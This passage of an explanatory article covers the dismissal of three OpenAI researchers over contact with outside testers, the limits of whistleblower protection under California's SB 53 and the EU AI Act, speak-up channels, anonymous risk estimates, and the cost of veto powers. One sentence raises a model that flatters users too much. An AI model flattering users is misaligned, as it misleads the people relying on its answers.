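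Whatever OpenAI's motive, former colleagues who can't tell which behaviour led to the dismissals may avoid anything similar, including legitimate conversations with outside testers. The three researchers asked OpenAI to clarify how staff may work with such groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Before the dismissals, Korbak had written publicly of being unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy to be allowed to say so.

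Nobody knows how many people have become more cautious. The claim that staff are afraid comes mainly from the three researchers, who have an interest in the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of those who remain. Mowshowitz pointed out that current employees had not commented, but they could be silent out of fear, loyalty or ignorance of the facts. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with outside testers. That has not happened so far, and OpenAI announced four such partnerships in November.

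At the end of October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An AI company can't punish them for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such reports and tell their directors about them every quarter.

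These protections are narrow. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The protections would not cover a tester who thought that a model flattered users too much. They also would not cover contractors, outside testers, or an engineer in another department who saw an alarming log, though other California laws protect employees in general when they report lawbreaking.

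SB 53 also doesn't list organisations such as METR among those an employee can safely report to. If the three researchers sued under it, they would do better to rely on their warnings to managers than on their conversations with outsiders. They would have to show that those warnings contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

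The European Union's rules protect more people but cover a different kind of report. The AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to violations of the act, and the directive protects contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They must be reporting a breach of the law, so a tester who believes that a legal release is reckless gets little help. Someone employed in San Francisco may also find the directive hard to use, because each member state enforces it through its own courts.

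### Speak-up channels and anonymous estimates

The simplest way to get a doubt past a reluctant manager is to send it directly to that manager's boss. In the early years of the Apollo programme, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun collected a one-page note each week from people two levels below him. In the earlier example, where three layers of managers each pass on 70% of warnings, skipping one layer would raise the share that arrive from 34% to 49%. NASA's *ASK Magazine* praises the notes for giving von Braun an unfiltered view, but that is an anecdote about a successful programme.

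Company hotlines provide better evidence. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed records from a large hotline provider in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). Companies whose staff made more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. This suggests that a busy hotline is a good sign, but it doesn't prove that the reports prevented any harm, because employees of well-run companies may be more willing to use the hotline. Also, most of the reports were about misconduct, which is easier to recognise than a doubtful safety claim.

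Anonymous estimates could reveal doubts that nobody wants to be the first to voice. Before a launch meeting, a company could ask everyone who worked on the tests for a probability of serious failure, and show the decision-maker the full range without names. The closest evidence comes from betting markets inside companies, where staff can back an unpopular forecast without having to argue for it in front of their boss. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied three firms in *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015) and found that the markets' forecasts were more accurate than those of the firms' own experts, with an average squared error up to 25% lower. But the markets at Google were too optimistic, and private forecasts can't correct an error that everyone shares.

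Those markets forecast outcomes that employees could soon check, such as sales and deadlines. Nobody seems to have tested whether anonymous estimates lead to better decisions about dangerous systems. Anonymity is difficult in a small team, where a specific doubt about one test may identify the only person who ran it. A company that knows who gave each answer can clear up misunderstandings, as Anthropic did after its staff survey, but people who expect a follow-up may choose an answer that is safer for themselves. A company could avoid this by having an outsider collect the answers and pass on any questions.

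### The cost of stopping

A dissent that goes on file costs very little if it turns out to be wrong, but a veto can be expensive. In January 2006 NASA launched New Horizons, a probe to Pluto, after Geveden had helped resolve a dispute about a fuel tank on its rocket. Missing that launch window would have added about $100 million to the bill and five years to the journey. If the rocket and probe were worth $1 billion, a delay would have made financial sense only if it removed at least a 10% chance of losing them. (This ignores the danger to people on the ground from the probe's nuclear power source, which would justify more caution.)

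Giving more people a veto catches more flaws but also blocks more sound systems. Suppose ten of 100 systems have a serious flaw, and each reviewer stops 60% of the flawed systems and 10% of the sound ones. One reviewer would stop six flawed systems and nine sound ones. If three reviewers judged independently and any of them could stop a system, they would stop about nine flawed systems and about 24 sound ones.

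The two extra reviewers therefore prevent about three more failures but cause about 15 more needless delays. That trade is worthwhile if a failure would sink a submarine and a delay would keep it in port for a week, but not if the failure would be a minor fault that the company could fix the next day. The extra reviewers would catch fewer flaws if all the reviewers read the same documents.

How well a veto works also depends on the expertise of the person who holds it. In 2003 Sullivan warned Congress that workforce cuts might soon leave the Navy without enough engineers to check submarine work properly.
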